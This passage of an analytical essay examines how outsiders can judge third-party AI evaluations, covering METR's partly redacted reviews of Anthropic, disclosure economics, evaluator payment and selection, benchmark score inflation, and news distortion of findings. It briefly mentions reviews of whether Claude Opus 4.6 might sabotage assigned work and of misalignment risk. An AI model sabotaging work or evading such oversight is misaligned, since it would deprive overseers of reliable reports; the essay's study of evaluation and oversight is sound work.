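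Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. The request was still open on 5 December.

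Byrne's distinction is a good one. White's concern was what competitors could do with the information, and they would not get it from a confidential reading unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic had already accepted some risk of a leak when it gave METR access. It may reasonably think the risk is greater with a committee of politicians, because it presumably cannot bind them by contract as tightly as METR's staff, but White did not make that argument in the letter.

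Committee members probably couldn't interpret training metrics themselves, but they could ask an independent expert to read the evidence and judge whether METR's conclusions follow from it. As in the earlier example of a reviewer who only reads the logs, this check can be worth almost as much as a second evaluation if the reviewer would notice mistakes. Everyone outside the committee would still rely on testimony, but from two sources instead of one. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic.

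Anthropic's agreement with METR is a weaker check, because METR took its data from Anthropic and both could make the same mistake if the records are misleading. Still, Anthropic has seen all the evidence, so it would have noticed if METR had misread a chart. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

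### The terms METR has worked under

METR's terms of publication have changed from one report to the next, even with the same developer. Not every redaction is as serious as those of November. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the text was reviewed before publication. Sato, a member of METR's team, later listed what had been removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

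In other cases METR has reviewed a report by the developer, so it has had to judge what the developer left out of its own text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. It did something similar for its 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. The public version had five redactions, each with a footnote, and METR (2026) read the original text. METR (2026) set out four criteria for judging the redactions:

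- their general nature and scope
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic revised that sabotage report, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differed.

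A report can also depend on hidden evidence without containing any redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of its staff, but gave readers only summaries. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR had not considered whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. But METR had seen some of the evidence, and found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). An outsider with only the summary would have had little chance of spotting this.

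METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, opens with a single statement about redactions that covers all four. The terms were strictest for an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which discloses that Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely.

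| METR's report in 2026 | Terms that METR described | What METR reported about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March (METR) | METR read Anthropic's report without redactions | Five, all in Anthropic's own report |
| Pilot study of four developers, February to March (METR) | METR could say whether redacted information had mattered | None important to its conclusions, except where noted |
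| Automated research, February risk report, May (METR) | METR saw some of the non-public evidence | No specific ones to comment on, but much evidence not public |
| Misalignment, August risk report, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | None, though after Anthropic's feedback METR made minor changes to wording and improved some of its method |
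| Automated research, August risk report, November (METR) | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | All the important ones described in the text |
| Acceleration of research, November (METR) | The same | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because Anthropic had just announced a new arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Under this arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026), but it can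 still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Giving up the veto is a real improvement because it lets readers compare the number of favourable and unfavourable reviews. Suppose a developer vetoes every unfavourable review. Each favourable review is still as reliable as it would have been without the veto, because the evaluator had to reach a favourable conclusion to write it. But if five evaluators examine a model and three of them find it dangerous, the public will see two reassuring reports and may never learn about the other three. A veto can also affect the text of a report, because an evaluator who fears it may write more gently from the start. Jurkovic and colleagues could say that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review, but that doesn't show whether they had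 already softened the first draft.

### When silence is bad news

Two economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), reach much the same conclusion about withheld information. If a seller can prove facts about a product at no cost and cannot lie about them, buyers should assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

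Suppose a developer has a file of evidence about a model's safety, which an expert would score anywhere from 0 (alarming) to 100 (reassuring), with every score equally likely. If the public assumed that an unpublished file was average, it would score the file 50, and any developer with a better one would publish. The files still hidden would all score below 50, with an average of 25. Once the public realised this, it would score an unpublished file 25, so developers with files between 25 and 50 would publish too. The average of the remaining files would then be 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer has published except one with the very worst file, which has nothing to gain by publishing.

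Unravelling needs strong assumptions, including that publishing costs nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) considers a manager who has news for investors but loses something by releasing it, for example because competitors can use it too. Such a manager will withhold bad news, and also good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

The same file can illustrate this. Let c be the cost of publishing, in points, and let t be the score below which developers stay silent. The public gives an unpublished file the average of the hidden ones, which is t/2. A developer whose file scores exactly t does equally well either way, so

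t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If publishing a file harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, developers with files below 20 stay silent, and the public should give an unpublished file a 10. If the harm is 30 points, the threshold is 60 and the public should give an unpublished file a 30, although it might be anything from very bad to slightly better than average. If the harm is 50 points or more, nobody publishes and the public learns nothing from silence.

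*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that silence is also ambiguous when the public does not know whether there is anything to disclose. A developer that publishes no forecast of its next model's abilities may be hiding an alarming forecast, or may never have made one.

In practice, people do not reliably draw even the simple inference. In a laboratory disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), senders tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A legislator who has never thought about what is missing from a system card is probably making the same mistake.

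### Trade secrets

If competitors learned which of Anthropic's training methods had worked and which bottlenecks remained, they could save months of experiments. Anthropic would want to hide such details whether or not they supported METR's conclusions, so readers can learn little about the details from the fact that they were redacted.

The legislator can use Bayes' rule to see how much this matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a passage would undermine a report's conclusion, and that the developer would redact such a passage 95% of the time. If the passage is about training methods, the developer might also redact it 80% of the time when it was harmless, so learning of the redaction should raise her 20% only to about 23%. If the passage is about a staff survey, which competitors could hardly use, the developer might redact a harmless one only 10% of the time, so the redaction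 should raise her 20% to about 70%. She should therefore find out what kind of information is missing before she decides how suspicious to be. METR's table of redacted evidence lets her do that, and it also removes the ambiguity Dye described, because it shows that forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress exist.

A developer can call almost anything a trade secret, and the legislator cannot check that claim without reading the redacted passage, as an evaluator may have done. In its reviews of the report on Opus 4.6, METR made a practice of assessing whether the stated reasons for the redactions were good ones. Brinsa observes that in November METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. The missing endorsement is not a clear sign of disapproval, because Verrecchia's argument applies to evaluators too. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect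 its future access to companies, so it might keep quiet about a mild objection and speak up only about a serious one.

Unravelling also requires the public to know what the developer wants it to believe. A car dealer always wants the car to seem better than it is, but Anthropic might want investors to think that its research is accelerating quickly and regulators to think that it isn't. Even if the legislator suspects that Anthropic chose the redactions in its own interest, she can't tell whether the hidden evidence would have raised or lowered METR's figure without knowing which audience mattered more to Anthropic.

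### Reading a redaction statement

The models of disclosure have only two parties, one who knows and one who doesn't. An evaluator is a third, who has seen the hidden evidence and can publish a conclusion based on it. If Anthropic alone had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, and had withheld the data, readers would have had to guess what the data showed. But METR based its conclusion on the data, so the legislator has less reason to ask what Anthropic is hiding and more reason to ask whether METR interpreted the data well. That depends on METR's competence and honesty, and she can find out more about those than about a training run.

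This works only if the developer cannot edit the conclusion. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions in November, and Brinsa writes that METR kept sole control of its methods. If Anthropic had been able to edit the estimate of "about twice", the legislator would again have had to interpret what the developer left unsaid.

A reader learns most from a statement about redactions when the evaluator also says what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. METR did this in May, when it wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original February report, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A reader learns from this that Anthropic's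 published case was weak, that the conclusion was probably right anyway, and roughly what made the difference. METR's statement is also a fairly blunt criticism of a company it depends on for access.

Even a blunt evaluator can describe only the redactions it knows about. If a developer withholds a document, the evaluator has nothing from it to redact, so a report with no redactions may come from an evaluator that saw nothing sensitive. The October review, for example, had no redactions, but Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. The legislator should give more weight to METR's November study, despite what Anthropic removed from it.

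A developer can also end a line of inquiry before it produces a result. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. Because METR mentioned the dropped check, readers can at least ask whether Anthropic had a good practical reason or expected an embarrassing answer.

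## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer makes many of the decisions that shape an evaluation before there is a report to redact. It chooses which evaluator to invite, what the evaluator may look into, which version of the model to hand over and when, and whether to invite the same people next time. Anthropic, for example, dropped METR's check of how it divides its computing power, and did not have to edit METR's report to do so. If a developer makes these choices in its own interest, the public record will favor it even when every evaluator is honest.

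Suppose a model can give real help with making a dangerous virus, and its developer knows two evaluators who test for this. One has biologists work with the model for weeks and would find the ability 90% of the time. The other uses multiple-choice questions and would find it 30% of the time. If the developer chose between them by coin toss, the report would miss the ability 40% of the time. Always hiring the second evaluator would raise that to 70%, yet a legislator could check everything that evaluator had ever published without finding a false statement. The developer may have no bad motive for choosing the second evaluator, because the multiple-choice test is quicker, cheaper and easier to fit in before a release.

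The industry's own guidance leaves these choices with developers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers set up, describes companies bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible, but the developer decides which signals are meaningful and whether outsiders run their own tests or only review the company's. The Forum notes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in how staff carried out the tests. A developer with a bug in its scoring software could therefore commission such a review and publish the favourable result in good faith.

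OpenAI promises that no payment to an evaluator, whether in money or in free use of its models, ever depends on the results. But an evaluator that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, according to contract excerpts OpenAI has published, so an evaluator that objected to them could not freely tell readers why.

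### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how this kind of arrangement affects reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's pollution regulator had required many factories to hire private auditors, who measured air and water pollution three times a year and submitted a yearly report. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid the bill.

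Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at some Indian plants but not others. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), the experiment covered 473 plants. In 233 of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives the fee as a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent teams repeated the measurements after a random 20% of these audits, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other 240 plants kept the existing system, in which nobody routinely verified the reports.

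To check the auditors' reports, the researchers also sent teams to take their own readings at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. J-PAL puts the average gain in accuracy at 0.21 standard deviations, enough that by the end of the experiment the reports were statistically indistinguishable from the truth.

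The regulator used the more honest reports to enforce the law, and within six months plants in the new system were emitting significantly less than the rest. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Many of the same audit firms worked in both groups. J-PAL reports that accuracy differed even within a single firm, which shaded its figures when a client had hired it but gave honest ones when the regulator had sent it. A legislator would therefore have learned much more by asking who was paying for a particular audit than by looking up the firm's reputation.

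### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested several changes together, so their main comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. An AI evaluator that turns down the developer's money has made only one of those changes. If most of the effect in Gujarat came from auditors knowing that someone might repeat their measurements, refusing the money may do little by itself.

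A chimney is also much easier to measure again than a closed model. A second team can put the same kind of probe into the same stack and compare its reading with the auditor's. To retest a closed model, the team needs the developer's permission, and the developer may have replaced the model in the meantime. A different result may also only mean that one team was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Someone could recheck a sample of an evaluator's logs and scores, which would catch invented or careless results but not abilities the evaluator never drew out.

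Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but only a handful of groups can test a frontier model, and their skills differ. Irregular tests hacking ability and SecureBio tests knowledge of virology, so a lottery that swapped their assignments would produce worse reports than letting the developer choose. Someone other than the developer could still choose among the groups with the right skills, which would remove most of the same temptation.

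The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI evaluation, because Duflo and colleagues started from a system in Gujarat that they described as largely corrupted. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence against AI evaluators, but almost nobody has checked their work the way these researchers checked the auditors'.

AI evaluators also publish findings their hosts dislike, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's risk reports. The evidence from Gujarat is a good reason to want someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI reports are false.

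Credit ratings show that published evaluations can be skewed even when no evaluator lies. A company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it, and can first ask several agencies what rating they would give. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Skreta and Veldkamp model agencies that are all honest but make different errors. In their model, the issuer publishes the highest rating, so published ratings are too high on average. The bias is larger for more complex assets because honest raters disagree more about them.

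AI models are among the most complex assets. Suppose each of three honest evaluators has a 60% chance of finding an ability that a model has. A developer that hires one of them has a 40% chance of getting a report that misses the ability. If the developer privately consults all three and their results are independent, it has a 78% chance of getting at least one report that misses the ability, which it can then publish.

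### FrontierMath

A developer wants a high score when it is selling a model rather than reassuring people about it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

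Around the same time, many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has all the problems and solutions except a holdout set that Epoch keeps for checking. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said its contract had limited what it could disclose and that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal.

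According to Search Engine Journal, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he personally believed the 25% score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%.

Epoch offered several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and it might have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The released o3 also differed from the December model, because OpenAI had tuned it for everyday use and speed. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because it would hardly ever produce a gap of 15 percentage points on that many problems.

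Many people suspected that OpenAI had trained on the answers. Epoch's lower score is weak evidence against this, since a model that had memorised solutions should have done well on Epoch's test too. But the December model might have memorised them even if the model Epoch tested had not. The ordinary explanations are enough to account for the gap between the scores. OpenAI certainly gained the ability to run the test itself, in a setup of its choosing, and to have its score go unchecked for four months.

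The contract did leave Epoch AI free to test any model and publish the results, and Epoch published a figure less than half of the one from OpenAI, its funder. Epoch has also been candid about its own mistakes, and in June 2026 it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors had nothing to do with OpenAI's funding, so a reader who worried only about the funding would have missed them.

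### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that a few large developers had been able to test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

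Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model can raise the score even if all the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation), the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result, but anyone can check the best-of-27 calculation.

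LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that private testing was open to every developer under rules that had been public since March 2024. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated all the versions as equally good. The objection is reasonable, because if the versions differ, the one with the highest score is probably better, and a developer does nothing wrong by releasing it. Votes cast after release will also gradually remove any part of the score that was due to luck. But a reader who sees only one score still needs to know how many versions the developer tested.

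Meta's Llama 4 entry reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but it was an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not get. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The votes were genuine throughout, and neither side's argument about luck covers what happened. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and changed the policy.

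### METR's rules

METR takes no payment from AI companies. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model usage from developers. A developer could withdraw this benefit, but it would be hard for METR to refuse, since an evaluator has to run the models and would become the developer's customer if it paid for them.

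An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest too. Bot Mutiny reports that during the November study of Anthropic, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. This is a reasonable precaution, because developers most want to hire the people best able to judge them. American law is stricter with accounting firms, which generally have to wait a year before auditing a company whose finance chief came from the firm's own audit team.

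METR has remarked that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Rules about money don't remove this pressure, because even a donor-funded evaluator has nothing to report if developers stop giving it access to their models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

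Gyges is right that METR could not restrain Anthropic the way a bank regulator restrains a bank. But a reader who only wants to know what a model can do just needs METR to notice the truth and publish it. Friendships matter to her only if they interfere with that. They might, most likely by making a company's explanations sound more convincing than they should. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, so the ties have not silenced it, but they may still have had some effect.

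### Accenture and the White House Accord

In October 2026 Anthropic set out what it looks for in an evaluator. One requirement is expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. Another is independence, meaning the evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

One of the evaluators it named was Accenture, the consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, and that Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

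Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it may pass the financial test. The operational test is harder to pass, because Accenture has built its own work around Claude and helps clients adopt AI, which gives it reasons to hope that Claude is safe. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It would prefer pooled or government funding, and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

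| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat, new system | The regulator, at random | A central pool |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors, with free usage from Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, if Accenture agrees | Anthropic |

AI developers will probably sign more contracts like Accenture's. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic noted when it announced the Accenture partnership that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. Companies may therefore choose their auditors before there are standards for what auditors must be shown.

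The Accord should still help readers if it brings scrutiny to companies that had little. Brundage (2026) notes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. But a company that hires its own auditor is using the same arrangement that Gujarat had before the experiment.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into, which is closer to the reformed system. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. A common fund would keep an evaluator from losing income for annoying one company. It would not help much if that company could still choose its evaluator, or if the developers could together cut the fund's money after a bad year.

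### Government evaluators

Public institutes such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States do not depend on developers' fees, so a developer cannot threaten their budgets by taking its business elsewhere. They are less separate from the rest of the field than they look, however, since AISI is one of METR's funders.

Governments have interests in the results. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the occasion to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be correct, and other people can check them because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. The legislator should be more careful when a government makes a similar claim about a closed model, or when it reports that a domestic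 company's model is safe.

Britain has no AI developer as large as the American ones to protect, but its government wants good relations with them. In 2025 the department that houses AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. AISI also needs these companies' cooperation to test models before release, so it shares METR's problem with access, though not its problem with money.

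Some government testing is also more secretive than any private evaluator's. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that the public will not learn which companies take part, who the trusted partners are or what criteria the testers use. People could then suspect that a model passed through favouritism or failed because of a political grudge, and they would have no way to check.

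Londoño accepts that governments should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar view in a post that AISI summarises. It wants evaluators to state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, while withholding hazardous material such as data on biological weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards. A legislator could use such a report to check whether the testers looked for the ability she is worried about, which she cannot do if she hears only that a model passed a secret test.

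## How non-specialists can tell which evaluators to trust

Most people who hear about an evaluation read a news story or an automatic summary, not the evaluator's report, so a legislator who wants to judge METR first has to find out what METR claimed. In November METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

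On the technology site Paktechstan, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) made a different claim, that METR saw a serious danger of progress speeding up even more, "by a factor of 1.3 to 3". METR's range expressed uncertainty about the current speed-up, but Faisal presented it as a forecast of further speed-up. Faisal also put the current speed-up at 1.9, so a reader who believed both figures would think that Anthropic's models might soon improve at 2.5 to 5.7 times their old rate. Most of the article is accurate, including its account of the redaction terms, so a reader could not have spotted the mistake by judging how careful the writer seemed.

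The Associated Press made smaller changes. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. They left out the range of 1.3 to 3 and mentioned well-specified tasks only further down, with several of METR's other caveats. The Utah broadcaster KSL carried the story as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and its page summary also dropped the word "around".

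Chan and Huamani also wrote that METR's researchers had found there were no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in the much shorter *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, wrote that METR had found no "obvious" bottlenecks, which leaves open the possibility that there were some METR did not find. Even specialist commentators make slips like this. Mowshowitz labelled the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, which suggests that METR had calculated it. METR calculated an interval only for the benchmark index, from 1.5 to 2.8.

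Le Fil IA, a French site, publishes news written by software without a person reading it first. The headline of its *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026) said that Anthropic had masked "l'essentiel" of the report, which can mean most of it or the part that matters. METR had said that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Le Fil IA and Faisal also both reported that Parliament made the demand, but the letter came from the chair of one committee.

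One of the more faithful short summaries came from Anthropic. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, kept the words "around" and "well-specified tasks" and mentioned the substantial uncertainty about AI's share. White left out the range too, but a reader who trusted the newspaper over the company on principle would have understood what METR said less accurately.

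### How often summaries exaggerate

These examples cannot show how common the problem is. Sumner and colleagues (2014) measured it for health research in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared each of 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011 with its journal article and the news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article.

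| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but far more often it was already in the press release. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out that press officers and journalists each exaggerated because the research was exciting. Still, gaps this large suggest that the first short version of a finding matters a great deal. For an AI evaluation, that version may be the evaluator's summary or the developer's announcement, and the legislator should check which one a journalist used.

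Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran a similar comparison for AI summaries in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as "the drug helps patients" where the researchers had written that it helped the patients in their trial. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. Those models are well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But they tended to drop limits of the same kind as "on well-specified tasks".

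The legislator can avoid most of this by reading the evaluator's own summary, which is usually a page or two. This helps most when a news story gives a range or says that testers found nothing, since news coverage distorted those parts of METR's findings most. She still has to decide whether to believe the evaluator.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman's *Experts* is about a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

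**Arguments.** Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice can check from those that only an expert can. Most expert arguments contain both. For example, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

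The argument has three steps. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If the growth of computing power has not sped up, methods must be improving more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra puts the figure at 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model,

speed-up in methods = (speed-up in labour)^a

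where a is the weight of labour relative to experiments. If the two matter equally, a is one half, and labour must have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times and calls it very uncertain.

A legislator can follow this and check the squaring, but she can't tell whether a is one half. If it were one third, the second step would give 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9. Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a poll. But METR treated that poll as very loose evidence, so the match shouldn't reassure her much.

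Goldman suggests that a novice can also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other keeps failing to, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though the first may just have had more practice at debating. The legislator can better judge an evaluator by checking whether it applies the same standard when the result is convenient. In May METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that risk was low, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In November METR gave very little weight to the staff poll, although it pointed to a dramatic speed-up. The legislator could notice this consistency by comparing the two documents, without knowing any machine learning.

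A closed model limits this kind of evidence because the developer can remove premises from the argument. Cotra points out that Anthropic did this with METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration.

Agreement from other experts supports a claim only to the extent that they could have disagreed, for the reasons given earlier about dependent evaluators. Cotra's post adds an argument but does not re-examine the data. It can also seem to have more support from METR than it does. Mowshowitz quotes it with "METR" beside Cotra's name, although Cotra says that the opinions do not represent the organisation.

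The developer of a closed model can also prevent a second opinion, whereas another hospital can run its own trial when a drug company's looks doubtful. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. If a developer turns a second tester away, readers may mistake a single uncontradicted report for consensus.

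**Credentials.** AI evaluators, unlike surgeons, have no licence that an outsider can check. A doctorate in machine learning is some evidence of competence, but little evidence that someone can get the best performance out of a particular model. The most relevant appraisals come from people who have worked with the evaluator, many of whom work for developers. For example, according to Chan and Huamani, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR in September as a suitable outside evaluator. Amodei is well placed to judge METR's staff, but he also leads the company that METR was evaluating. His recommendation counts for a bit more because METR had by then publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and a company that only wanted a flattering evaluator would probably have picked another one.

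**Interests.** A legislator can often find out from public documents who pays an evaluator and who gives it access to a model, even when the model is closed. Bias is harder to detect when, as Goldman notes, a whole field shares it, because comparing the field's members won't reveal it. Many people take jobs at AI evaluators because they worry about AI, a motive that no disclosure form covers. They may find it easier to believe that models are powerful than that they are not.

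At least one prominent METR result goes against such a leaning. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. METR released the data and code, and an economist replicated the statistics. The trial measured early-2025 tools in one setting, so it does not conflict with the November estimate. Its publication is fairly good evidence that METR is willing to publish results that make AI look weak.

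Goldman was most hopeful about judging experts by their track records, because some claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. An ordinary person cannot verify an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens. Experts who prove themselves this way can then vouch for others.

A short record can be surprisingly informative. Suppose a good evaluator's checkable claims turn out right 90% of the time and a poor one's 60% of the time, and the legislator starts out undecided about which kind she is dealing with. If five independent claims out of five turn out right, she should multiply her odds by

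(0.9 / 0.6)^5 ≈ 7.6

and be about 88% confident that the evaluator is a good one. If four out of five turn out right, she should be only 56% confident. One failure almost cancels four successes, because good evaluators rarely fail in this example. The claims also have to be hard enough that a poor evaluator would get some of them wrong. Anyone can predict that next year's models will score higher than this year's.

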